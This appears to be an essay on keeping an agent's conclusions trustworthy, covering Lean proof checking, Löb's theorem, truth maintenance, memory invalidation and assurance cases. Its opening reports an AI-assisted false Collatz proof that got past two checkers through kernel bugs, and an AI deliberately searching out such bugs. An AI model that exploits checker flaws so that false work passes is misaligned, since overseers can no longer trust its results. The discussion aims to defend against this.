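In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. The disproof was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel sometimes generated an auxiliary definition that omitted one of the original parameters, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for that parameter. A user could exploit this to prove anything. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a short version of the exploit.

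The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda inspected the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but the week-old copy had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both flaws. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug. A second checker helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. The library's figure of 0.931 was calculated on the same assumption about the scan and the review, and that assumption is weaker when something is searching for a proof that gets past both checkers.

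Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proof of correctness. Anthropic's Claude wrote the first, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes the guarantee that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of a falsehood. But Lean's official kernel checked the proof of this guarantee, so the regress returns. The proof also assumes that the set theory is consistent, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. A Rust translation, called con-ron, guards against compiler bugs, since two compilers are unlikely to share one.

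### The meaning of the formal statement

No checker can decide whether a formal theorem is the one people had in mind. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A few lines of Lean state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed. This mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because a proof could pass the checker without anyone noticing the mistake.

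How much a person has to read to check a formal statement varies. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, which a company called Axiom proved in Lean, about 5,600 lines of definitions matter. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those lines carefully, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was Axiom's proof of it. The code can also prove something other than the headline result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 290 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

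A checked theorem also does not show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. OpenAI published a proof, with Lean code, that certain solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow blow up. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI can change the argument while trying to write code that Lean will accept. The formal theorem still holds in that case, but a reader who wants to rely on the written argument has to check it separately.

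### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

All these questions came up at once on November 20, 2026, when Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in 175,187 files. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof, using four criteria from the Xena Project's post.

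The first assumption was that the formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. The second was that the code compiles, and dozens of people reported compiling it and obtaining the same exported proof. The third was that the code proves the right statement. To check this, community members put the hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools found that it exactly matched Alpöge's theorem. The last was that the proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including Lean's kernel, con-leche and con-ron. They worked on a plain data file exported from the code, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

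Sutherland (2026) published logs of many of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The export is about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche in a little over three. The older copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean stopped without a verdict because they did not support one of the definitions. Sutherland recorded this as "declined" and noted that it was not a rejection, much as Doyle distinguished "out" from "false".

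Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, started again from the published archive. He and Claude Code scanned the source for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, compiled all the files and listed the axioms, which were the three standard ones. They then replayed everything through Lean's kernel and ran nanoda on the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on. There were no errors. On November 25 a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and all six kernels he tried accepted it. He could not run the usual sandbox, a sealed environment for untrusted code, on his computing cluster, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

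People still had to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause, along with four related theorems that Alpöge proved at the same time. The hypothesis is about the zeta function ζ, which takes complex numbers as inputs. In Mathlib's version, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. The first exception is necessary because ζ is also zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the real part is not ½.

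The exception for 1 arose because ζ has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean has a value everywhere. The construction that David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) happens to give about −0.977 at 1. Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis had no exception for 1, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would have been false. Since the value is not 0, the exception makes no logical difference.

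Even a twenty-line statement depends on the definitions it uses. The original proof and the shorter one use different versions of Mathlib, so the same text could in principle have two meanings, and comparing the text of the two statements would not reveal the difference. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions matched but some lower-level ones did not, and nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent.

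The certification dealt with most of the kinds of assumption in the library example. The axiom list covers completeness, the comparison tools cover identity, and using several checkers reduces the risk from faulty software. The assumption that no contrary evidence exists has no counterpart here, because proofs are monotonic: adding premises doesn't invalidate them. The Lean Language Reference lists most of the remaining risks: the logic might be unsound, all the checkers might share a bug, the comparison tool or the sandbox might be faulty, or people might have misread the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, these risks are very small.

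The checks don't explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, a 265-page working draft from the same week, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses that the guide does not prove outright.

### Why a system cannot certify all its own proofs

An agent often reads records that it wrote itself. Suppose its memory contains the line "I proved that version 2 never reads outside its own memory area", without the proof. The agent could rely on that line if it had a general rule that whatever it has proved is true. But if it reasons in a fixed formal system, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that it can't prove this rule, however careful it has been.

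Let T be a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic (PA). Statements and proofs can be coded as numbers, so T can express facts about its own proofs. Write □F for "F has a proof in T". Three facts hold for any such system:

1. If T proves F, then T proves □F.
2. T proves that if □(F → G) and □F, then □G.
3. T proves that if □F, then □□F.

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □F → F, then T proves F. The proof uses a method of Gödel's for constructing statements that refer to themselves. For any F, it yields a statement L that is equivalent, provably in T, to "if L has a proof, then F":

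```
 1.  L ↔ (□L → F)           Gödel's construction
 2.  □(L → (□L → F))        from 1, by fact 1
 3.  □L → □(□L → F)         from 2, by fact 2
 4.  □L → (□□L → □F)        from 3, by fact 2
 5.  □L → □□L               fact 3
 6.  □L → □F                from 4 and 5
 7.  □F → F                 what T proves by assumption
 8.  □L → F                 from 6 and 7
 9.  L                      from 1 and 8
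10.  □L                     from 9, by fact 1
11.  F                      from 8 and 10
```

Only line 7 relies on trust. The other lines hold for any F, so once T proves "if T proves F, then F", it can prove F without using any evidence for F.

If T could prove that whatever it proves is true, it could prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove this general rule. It can prove individual cases of □F → F, but only when it can already prove F, and then the agent doesn't need the rule. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows, since "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that T is consistent.

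A stronger system can prove the rule for T. For example, set theory proves that every theorem of PA is true. But the same question then arises about the stronger system, which needs a still stronger one, and so on. For the same reason, the proof about con-leche had to assume that a set theory is consistent. Without an outside assumption, Lean would have been proving its own consistency.

### Rechecking a stored proof

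The difficulty disappears if the agent has kept the proof. In the notation of justification logic, t:F here means that a particular sequence of lines t is a proof of F. PA does prove the factivity principle, t:F → F, for each given t and F, as Artemov (2026) explains in *Provability of Consistency*. Artemov and Tyko Strassen proved this in 1992.

PA proves "if t:F, then F" whether or not t is a proof of F, because it can check which is the case by a finite computation. If t is a proof of F, then PA proves F, and so it also proves the conditional. If t is not a proof of F, then PA proves that t:F is false, and the conditional follows.

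Löb's theorem does not apply, because □F states only that some proof of F exists. PA can check any particular t, but it has no single argument that covers every t. Likewise, PA proves for each number n that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, but it cannot prove its own consistency, which is the single statement that this holds for every n.

Artemov draws a larger conclusion from a procedure that, given any n, constructs a PA proof that n is not the code of a contradiction. PA can verify that this procedure always works. He argues that this proves PA's consistency within PA, and that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem is mistaken. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the method to set theory but stresses that it does not yield the single sentence that Gödel ruled out. Whether the procedure counts as a consistency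 proof is debatable. It shows that every case has a proof, but concluding that every case is true requires trusting PA's proofs in general, a step that Löb's theorem blocks.

However that dispute is resolved, the agent can recheck its proof about version 2 only if it stored the proof. If it stored just the word "proved", it has to trust the proof's author, even if it wrote the proof itself.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, considers storing proofs a waste of space. An older design, which goes back to Robin Milner, lets only a protected part of the program create theorems, so it doesn't need to store proofs. Paulson compares storing them to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI at OpenAI had found several more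 bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. The AI found these bugs through a deliberate search, not in proofs people were relying on, so Paulson's observation may still hold for everyday use. But AI systems that write proofs may also search for such bugs, so storing their proofs for independent checking seems a sensible precaution.

Few of the library agent's other entries could work this way. Rerunning the scanner on version 2 produces new evidence about the file, but it doesn't establish that the first scan happened or that its result was sound.

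## Stating in advance what would invalidate a conclusion

The library agent can't prove that the signing key will stay valid, but it can record now that it will stop relying on *k* if the key is revoked. Notations for such conditions date from the late 1970s, when Jon Doyle gave each justification two lists and Raymond Reiter introduced default rules.

### In-lists, out-lists and default rules

In Doyle's system, a justification has an *in-list* of statements that the program must accept and an *out-list* of statements that it must not. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-Based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, writes it as ⟨I | O → c⟩, where I is the in-list, O the out-list and c the conclusion. The library needs three justifications (a dash marks an empty list):

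```
⟨ s, k  |  –         →  safe    ⟩
⟨ r, k  |  –         →  safe    ⟩
⟨ safe  |  advisory  →  release ⟩
```

The third line contains the advisory exception. Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, treats a justification as a restriction on what the program may believe. If every statement on the in-list is in and every statement on the out-list is out, the conclusion must be in. The agent must therefore accept "release" as long as "safe" is in and "advisory" is out. Once someone records an advisory, it becomes what Beck calls a *spoiler*, a statement that makes the justification invalid. The program stores a spoiler for each failed justification, so the record can show why "release" is out.

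An out-list can also include a statement that disables a rule. If the scan rule's out-list contains "scan rule revoked", adding that statement as a fact turns the rule off. Beck mentions this as a way to simulate removing a rule, which Doyle's procedure didn't otherwise support. Reinstating the rule requires a new copy with a new revocation statement in its out-list, so the store keeps growing.

Exceptions can also conflict with each other. Suppose a program opens a precautionary advisory for every release. Then "release" requires that no advisory is open, but "advisory" follows from "release". No marking satisfies both rules, and Beck shows that Doyle's procedure would relabel two such statements forever. To avoid this, the release rule would have to refer only to advisories that were open before the release.

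A default rule in the sense of Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, has a prerequisite, a condition that must stay consistent with what the program knows, and a conclusion. The advisory exception looks like this:

```
safe  :  no advisory is open
────────────────────────────
          release
```

If the agent accepts "safe", and nothing it knows rules out "no advisory is open", it concludes "release". Reiter described default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. (In default logic, "justification" is the name for the middle condition alone, which can confuse people who read both literatures.)

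The two versions usually agree, but Doyle's system checks the mark on one stored statement, whereas Reiter's rule depends on everything that follows from what the agent knows. Suppose the agent learns that the publisher has issued either an advisory or a licence notice, and then that it wasn't a licence notice. Together these facts imply an advisory, which blocks Reiter's rule. In Doyle's system, "release" stays in until the problem solver infers "advisory" and stores it. Reiter's version is safer here but much harder to run, since no program can test consistency in every case in full first-order logic.

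Neither notation makes anyone look for advisories. If nobody enters the advisory into the record, both versions go on supporting the release.

### Kinds of condition and who can observe them

A condition is useful only if someone or something can notice when it is met. This varies with the kind of condition:

| Kind of condition | Library example | Who or what can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Source withdrawn | The reviewer retracts the review | The reviewer, and whoever the reviewer tells |
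| Version superseded | The publisher replaces the file offered as version 2 | The package registry, or any program that compares hashes |
| Time limit reached | Thirty days have passed since the scan | Any program with a clock |
| Measured value outside a range | The scanner's database was more than seven days old | The scanning service, or a program that reads its report |
| Contrary evidence found | A researcher publishes a working attack | Someone who reads the post and sees that it applies to version 2 |
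| Inference rule revoked | The security team no longer accepts a clean scan and a valid key as enough | The team, or the program that stores its rules |
| Definition changed | "Safe" must now also mean that the library collects no personal data | The team, since no file or report has changed |

An agent can't detect some of these changes by rereading its own memory. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers which discount code to use for a billing plan. A manager then switches the plan from SUMMERSALE25 to WINTERLAUNCH26 on the server. The agent's memory still contains the old code, and nothing in it shows that the plan has changed.

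In Wu's remedy, the server attaches a version stamp for each of its tables to every response. The agent stores each remembered fix with the stamp of each table it depended on, and discards the fix when any of those stamps changes. The server also sends a short hash of its rules, even with successful responses, because a rule can change while the agent's requests still go through. The version stamps worked without a failure in about 9,400 test episodes, which is unsurprising because the check only compares two strings. The method depends on the server updating its stamps.

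A conclusion can remain valid after a value it relied on changes. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has decided a customer should get an £80 refund, based on five premises: the order arrived, it had a defect, nobody has refunded it yet, £80 is within the refund limit of £100, and the agent has the authority. If the company lowers the limit to £90, the stored limit is out of date but the decision stands. If the limit falls to £70, the decision fails. The design therefore stores each premise in a form that a program can evaluate again, such as "amount ≤ current limit". It doesn't rely on the agent's written rationale, because a program can't test that, though it may help an auditor.

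For a time limit, the main question is how long it should be. *ERRAND* (2026) models a fact that stops holding at rate λ and starts holding again at rate μ. If q₀ is the chance that a stored fact is already out of date, then after a time t without any observation the chance is:

```
q(t) = q∞ + (q₀ − q∞) · e^(−(λ + μ)t)      where q∞ = λ / (λ + μ)
```

Suppose an agent has just checked a fact for which both rates are 0.01 per day, so that it typically changes after about 100 days. The chance that the fact is out of date reaches 10% after 11 days and 23% after 30. If both rates double, it reaches 10% in half the time. A single thirty-day limit for every kind of fact is therefore hard to defend, although few teams will know the rates well. The count of days restarts whenever the agent observes the fact again. Some of these observations happen during its ordinary tasks, so the facts most likely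 to go out of date unnoticed are those that its tasks never involve.

Contrary evidence is the hardest kind to observe because someone has to work out that it contradicts the conclusion. *TRACE* (2026) applies explicit revocations and replacements directly but handles other evidence in two stages. A scanner proposes many pairs of an old statement and a later observation, and a verifier then checks whether each old statement could still be current given the observation. A confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation tied to the old destination, but a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary. Even when an old statement is invalidated, the new one has to pass its own checks before the agent uses it.

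*STALE* (2026) tests whether language models detect such implicit changes. After a conversation implies that a user no longer cycles to work, the first test is a direct question about whether the user still does. The second is a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user "rides every day", and the third is a request for a commuting plan that doesn't mention bicycles. An agent could pass the first test but fail the third, which is closer to how a stale belief causes trouble in practice.

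### Conditions on records that nobody has read

The condition "no advisory is open" depends on the absence of a record, so when the agent lists the records it relied on, it has no advisory to cite. If an advisory appears the next day, none of the listed records change, and a program that watches only those records will miss it.

Database designers ran into the same difficulty in the 1970s and called it the *phantom problem*. A program that locks every row matching a condition can still get a wrong answer if someone inserts a new matching row. One solution is a *predicate lock*, which covers every row that meets the condition, including rows that don't exist yet.

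In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for an AI assistant's memory. They generated 20 test worlds, each containing a year of one invented person's e-mail, messages, calendar, contacts, tasks and notes. The memory held 48 items derived from these records. Most were facts a model could read directly from a record, such as a contact's employer, but six depended on the person's own definitions. For example, the person might define an "important contact" as anyone with whom they had at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

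Each stored item had an invalidation key made up of the number of events its inputs had received, the version of the definition, and the language model that wrote the item. If any part changed, the memory discarded the item and derived it again. Xu and colleagues tried two ways of counting events. A *source key* counted every event in the sources an item drew on, such as the whole calendar. A *citation key* counted only events in the groups of records the model had cited from, such as a message thread.

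They then copied each world and made one kind of change in each copy: revised records, deleted records or new definitions. The citation key caught all 222 changes that the new definitions caused because it included the definition's version. But records kept changing afterwards, and the key missed 32.4% of all changed items in the worlds with new definitions and 16.9% in the worlds with revised records. Most of the misses were phantoms or records that had dropped out of a time window. If Dana was not an important contact in March, there was no reason to cite Dana's meetings, so a new meeting in April didn't affect the key even if it made Dana important.

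The source key missed at most 0.6% of the changes, but it also invalidated more than 99% of the items that had not changed, because every source received some event between checks. Using it amounted to refreshing the whole memory on a schedule. The right answer can change without any event when an old meeting falls outside the period in the definition. The source key caught these changes only if an unrelated event happened to arrive in the same source.

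Noticing a change is also only half the work. Xu and colleagues express the share of changed items that a memory gets right as

```
(1 − m) · r  +  m · a
```

where m is the share of changes it misses, r is its accuracy on items it derives again, and a is its accuracy on the rest. After a redefinition, a memory without a key got 7.5% of the changed definition items right. With the source key, it noticed nearly every change but got only 6.7% right, because the small open-weight model that wrote the items, Qwen3.5-9B, could not apply the definitions reliably. With exact recomputation in place of the model, the version with the key got all of these items right, compared with 61.8% without the key.

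A stronger model can be enough to make the key worthwhile. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 received every relevant record, it re-derived 91.8% of the changed definition items correctly, though this took up to 44,357 tokens per item. Qwen got 7.1% right with the same records, so better detection would not have helped it much. The worlds were synthetic and the definitions were single-sentence rules over tidy fields, which probably makes the exact recomputation look better than it would on real records. The phantom problem should be at least as bad in real records, where it is harder to tell what a definition covers.

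For the library, the agent should therefore store the search result along with which database it searched, when, and what it searched for ("open advisories that cover version 2"). A program can then check each new advisory against the stored query. The agent should also record that the database responded, so that a failed connection isn't mistaken for a search that found no advisories.

### Signposts

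A team still has to decide which assumptions to watch. Planners outside computer science have methods for this. One of the best developed is assumption-based planning, which Dewar, Builder and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, designed for the US Army (*Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993). The Army's long-range plans had relied on extrapolating trends.

The method starts from an existing plan. Planners list its assumptions and mark as important any that would require significant changes to the plan if false. They then identify which of these a plausible event could make false within the period the plan covers. For each vulnerable assumption, they define *signposts*, events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in its vulnerability.

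Finding the vulnerable assumptions takes imagination, and Dewar and colleagues used an exercise to prompt it. They told experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and having to say what the Army's role should now be. Before answering, the experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, which showed what they thought might have changed. One question was whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman. This challenged the assumption that the Army would keep a primary role in global stability. A software team could similarly ask a security engineer what they would want to know before releasing the library if they had been away for a year.

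Dewar and colleagues advise against removing assumptions from the list too early because they seem unlikely to fail. The Army had planned on being heavily deployed in Europe, and few people would have said that the most likely way for that deployment to end was for the Soviet threat to disappear.

Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls the important assumptions "load-bearing". A program can find some of a stored conclusion's load-bearing assumptions from its label. For example, *k* is load-bearing because it is in both support sets of "safe". Labels don't show how vulnerable an assumption is, though, so a program can't tell from the label whether the publisher is careless with keys.

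A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake, but such signposts aren't always available. In one future that the Army's planners explored, the United Nations took over international peacekeeping and the Army turned to domestic problems. A single UN intervention would not have shown that the UN was taking over, and it isn't obvious how many would. The planners could not find any single event that would clearly signal the Army's turn to domestic problems.

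Sometimes planners can identify a signpost in advance, meaning an event that would show an assumption may be failing. Dewar and colleagues retell Peter Schwartz's account of how the oil company Shell did this when it was considering a huge gas platform in the North Sea's Troll field. The case for the platform rested on gas prices, which would fall if Europe dropped its informal 35% limit on Soviet oil and gas. Shell's planners listed politicians and economists who might lead a Soviet opening, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. When Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as chief economic adviser in 1985, Shell had its signpost. However, people remember the signposts that worked, and Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method effective.

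Unlike an invalidation condition, a signpost can appear while the assumption still holds. If the registry reports that intruders got into the publisher's account, *k* may still be true, but the agent should check the key more often. Dewar also recommends *shaping actions*, which make an assumption less likely to fail, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. For a restaurant dinner, filling the car's tank is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. For the library, the team could ask the publisher to keep the key in secure hardware, and could have version 1 ready to restore.

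### Defeaters in assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as a drone or a medical device has a property such as safety. Engineers look for weak points in these arguments by searching for defeaters. Because the search follows the argument's structure, it is easier to apply to a justification tree than the planners' method is.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, look in three places. For each claim, they seek rebutting defeaters, and for each inference rule, undercutting ones. For each piece of evidence, they seek *undermining* defeaters, which are reasons to think that the evidence itself is bad. They begin the first two kinds with "Unless" and the third with "But". For the library, this produces:

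- "Version 2 is safe", unless someone demonstrates an attack on it.
- The scan passed, but the scanned file is not the one that the agent will upload.
- A clean scan and a valid key make a version safe, unless the scanner's database is out of date.

Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. One piece of evidence is a log with no user errors. They found three ways the inference from this log could fail: too few trials, unusual users or unusual conditions. They had ruled out only the first. Counting the other branches of the argument, they had eliminated four of six doubts, which they write as 4|6 but don't treat as a fraction. They note that the list of remaining doubts is more useful. In the keypad case, "unusual users" can serve directly as an invalidation condition, so the claim should be checked again if a hospital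 gives the device to a group unlike the one in the trials.

The Assurance 2.0 method requires every doubt about an assurance case to be resolved before the case counts as complete (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*). A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until someone investigates it, every affected claim, up to the top-level one, counts as unsupported. If the doubt proves correct, the developers must repair the case or the system, or explicitly accept a small residual risk. If it proves mistaken, they keep it as a comment with its refutation, so that anyone who later has the same doubt can find the answer.

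In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician argues that a new light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are fine. A reviewer objects that the light could still fail next month, so the electrician has to add a time limit to the claim by saying how long the light should last, and give evidence for it. When a defeater reveals a flaw in a system, one response they suggest is a runtime monitor, a program that detects and masks the dangerous condition during operation.

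When a case gives two arguments for a claim, so that an assessor who dislikes one can consider the other, Bloomfield and colleagues require both to succeed. Otherwise, developers could finish one argument and neglect the second. Under this rule, losing the scan would leave "safe" unsupported, even with the review in place. A team therefore has to decide whether its second argument is a substitute or an extra requirement before it can write the conditions that would invalidate its conclusion.

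*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers and proposes a standard form for recording defeaters. The form has fields for the affected claim, the trigger, how often it occurs, who identified it, how to monitor or mitigate it, what risk remains and whether the matter is still open. In one example, a drone's sensors disagree in glare or partial cloud, so it alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card lists those conditions as the trigger and gives the frequency as 15 in 100 test missions. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters were so general that they amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". A form can't prevent that, but an empty trigger field makes it obvious. They also warn that a team could fill in many cards about trivial defeaters to make its case look stronger than it is.

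### A complete record for the release

The record below combines these methods for the invented library. The agent scanned version 2 on November 24 and plans to upload it on December 1.

| Assumption | Condition | Observer | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k*: the signing key is valid | The publisher revokes the key | Agent, from the revocation list | At upload | Withdraw "safe" and stop the release |
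| *s*: the scan passed | The scanning service withdraws the result | Scanning service, by message | Within an hour of the message | Drop the scan route, and keep "safe" if the review route holds |
| The scan is recent enough | Thirty days have passed | Clock in the record store | December 24 | Scan again before relying on the scan route |
| *d*: the scanner's database was current | It was more than seven days old on November 24 | Agent, from the scan report | At upload | Update the database and scan again |
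| *r*: a review covers version 2 | The reviewer retracts or corrects the review | Reviewer, by message | Within a day of the message | Drop the review route, and keep "safe" if the scan route holds |
| All entries refer to one file | The upload's hash differs from a stored hash | Upload program | At upload | Drop each route whose hash differs |
| *n*: no advisory is open | The stored search finds an advisory, or the database does not answer | Agent | Ten minutes before upload, then daily | Stop the release, or warn users if it is already out |
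| *w*: the scan rule is in force | The rule's version changes | Program that stores the rules | At upload | Derive "safe" again |
| "Safe" keeps its meaning | The definition's version changes | Program that stores the definitions | At upload | Assess version 2 again |
| Nothing else important has changed | The publisher's staff, build system or dependencies change | Maintainer, from the registry's list of changes | November 30 | Review by hand before upload |

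Many of the deadlines fall at the upload because the agent can't recall a package once users have it. The responses for *s* and *r* each depend on the other route, which the agent can look up in the label.

The observer column deserves the most attention because even a correct condition will never trigger if the scanning service can't send messages or the reviewer doesn't know that the agent relied on the review. Naming an observer lets the team see this problem.

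### The qualification problem

The table lists ten conditions, but there are others. An intruder could have altered version 2 on the publisher's build server before the publisher signed it. Someone could have bribed the reviewer. A court could forbid the team to distribute the library. Dewar's dinner can fail because of a mudslide, a kitchen strike or a meteorite, and he admits that planners can't identify every way a plan might fail. Nobody can list all the exceptions to a useful rule, which artificial intelligence researchers call the *qualification problem*.

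John McCarthy's answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was *circumscription*, the presumption that a situation is as free of abnormalities as one's knowledge allows. The release rule would become "release a safe version unless something is abnormal", with separate lines stating that an advisory is abnormal, that a court order is abnormal, and so on. Anyone can then add an exception without rewriting the rule, and the agent doesn't have to rule out a meteorite strike before each release. The agent can therefore reason with an incomplete list of exceptions, but it will still miss any that nobody has listed or reported.

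An expiry date helps with unlisted exceptions because it applies whatever the cause. Suppose an intruder has altered the file on the build server. The key is valid, the hashes match and the scan passed, so none of the specific conditions is met. After thirty days the agent has to scan again, and by then the scanner's database may include the malicious code. The drawbacks are a month of exposure and many repeat scans that find nothing. Repeating a check also won't reveal a problem the check can't detect.

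A scheduled review by a person can catch more, since the reviewer can notice things that no field in the record mentions. Gohar and colleagues point out that systems for continuously updating assurance cases generally need their triggers specified in advance, so they don't handle changes of context. A review can, provided that it has a date, a responsible person and a definite question. A reviewer who is asked "Who can now publish under this name who couldn't when we approved it?" is more likely to find something than one who is asked "Is everything still all right?", which is easy to answer with a yes.

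The team can also write conditions on broad classes of change, as in the last row of the table. A rule about any change in the publisher's staff would catch a stranger taking over the project, even if nobody had foreseen how that could happen. But broad conditions can invalidate too much. The source key in *MemShift* missed almost nothing but invalidated nearly everything, and Wu found a similar problem when a change to one entry made an agent discard every fix derived from the same table. A broad condition should therefore normally lead to a check rather than an automatic withdrawal, much as *TRACE*'s scanner only proposes candidates for its verifier to examine.

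These three measures would probably catch the altered build or the new owner eventually, but not a flaw that the scanner can't detect, the reviewer overlooked and nobody has reported. Goodenough and colleagues observe that people are disturbed to learn that further doubts are always possible, but this is already true of every safety case. At some point the team has to decide that it has dealt with enough doubts and release the library.

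## Withdrawing conclusions after an assumption fails

Suppose the scanning service withdraws its result on December 1. The agent has to retract *s*, then find and update everything that depended on it, which is called *propagation*. Propagation can go wrong in two ways. A *leak* occurs when the program keeps a conclusion whose support is gone, such as "safe" after the publisher revokes the key. An *over-deletion* occurs when it withdraws a conclusion that still has other support, such as "safe" when only the scan result has been withdrawn.

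### Doyle's relabelling

Doyle's system keeps all of a statement's justifications on file but treats only one of them as its current support. Doyle described the procedure only informally, and Beck supplies a formal version with a removal step. In that version, an assumption such as *s* is in because it has a justification with two empty lists, which is always valid. When the assumption fails, the program does the following:

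1. Remove the justification that made the assumption in.
2. Mark the assumption "unknown", along with every statement whose current support leads back to it.
3. Go through the unknown statements. Mark a statement in if any of its justifications is valid, and out if all of them are invalid. Each new mark may settle further statements.
4. If some statements are still unknown, choose marks for them. Mark a statement in if it has a justification whose in-list is entirely in and whose out-list contains nothing that is in. Otherwise, mark it out.

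The library agent found the scan before the review, so the scan route is the current support for "safe". When the agent loses *s*, the program marks *s*, "safe" and "release" as unknown. Because *s* has no justification left, it goes out, and the scan route becomes invalid. The review route is still valid, so "safe" goes back in with new support. "Release" then goes back in too, because no advisory is in.

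If the agent loses *k* instead, both routes are invalid. The table shows the two cases, each starting from the original position:

| Statement | Before | After losing *s* | After losing *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | in | out | in |
| *k* | in | in | out |
| *r* | in | in | in |
| "Safe" | in, from *s* and *k* | in, from *r* and *k* | out, because *k* is out |
| "Release" | in, from "safe" and no advisory | in, from "safe" and no advisory | out, because "safe" is out |

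The justifications stay on file throughout. If the revocation was a mistake, the agent enters *k* again, and the same procedure restores "safe" and "release" without a new scan or review.

Step 2 is needed because support can be circular, even though in the first case the program ends up restoring almost everything it marked. Support is circular when, for example, the agent cites release notes into which it had copied "safe" itself. If the program only looked for another valid justification when *k* failed, it would find the notes still in and keep both statements. In Doyle's procedure the notes are already unknown at that point, so step 3 can't settle either statement. Step 4 then marks both out because neither has a justification whose in-list is entirely in. This meets the requirement in Doyle's 1978 memo that every believed statement have a non-circular proof from the basic hypotheses.

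### Loops with no labelling and loops with two

Out-lists can create loops that are harder to handle. The rule that opens a precautionary advisory for every release has no consistent labelling, and Doyle's procedure never finishes on it. The smallest loop of this kind is a statement *x* whose only justification is that *x* is out. If *x* is out, its justification is valid and it should be in, but marking it in makes the justification invalid. The procedure stops on this loop, but it wrongly marks *x* in and lists *x* as its own support. This error is probably more dangerous than an endless run, because it is easier to miss.

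Other loops have two consistent labellings. One of Beck's examples has three rules, which could arise in the library if the team is also considering a maintenance version, 1.9:

```
⟨ release 2  |  –            →  announce 2   ⟩
⟨ –          |  release 1.9  →  release 2    ⟩
⟨ –          |  announce 2   →  release 1.9  ⟩
```

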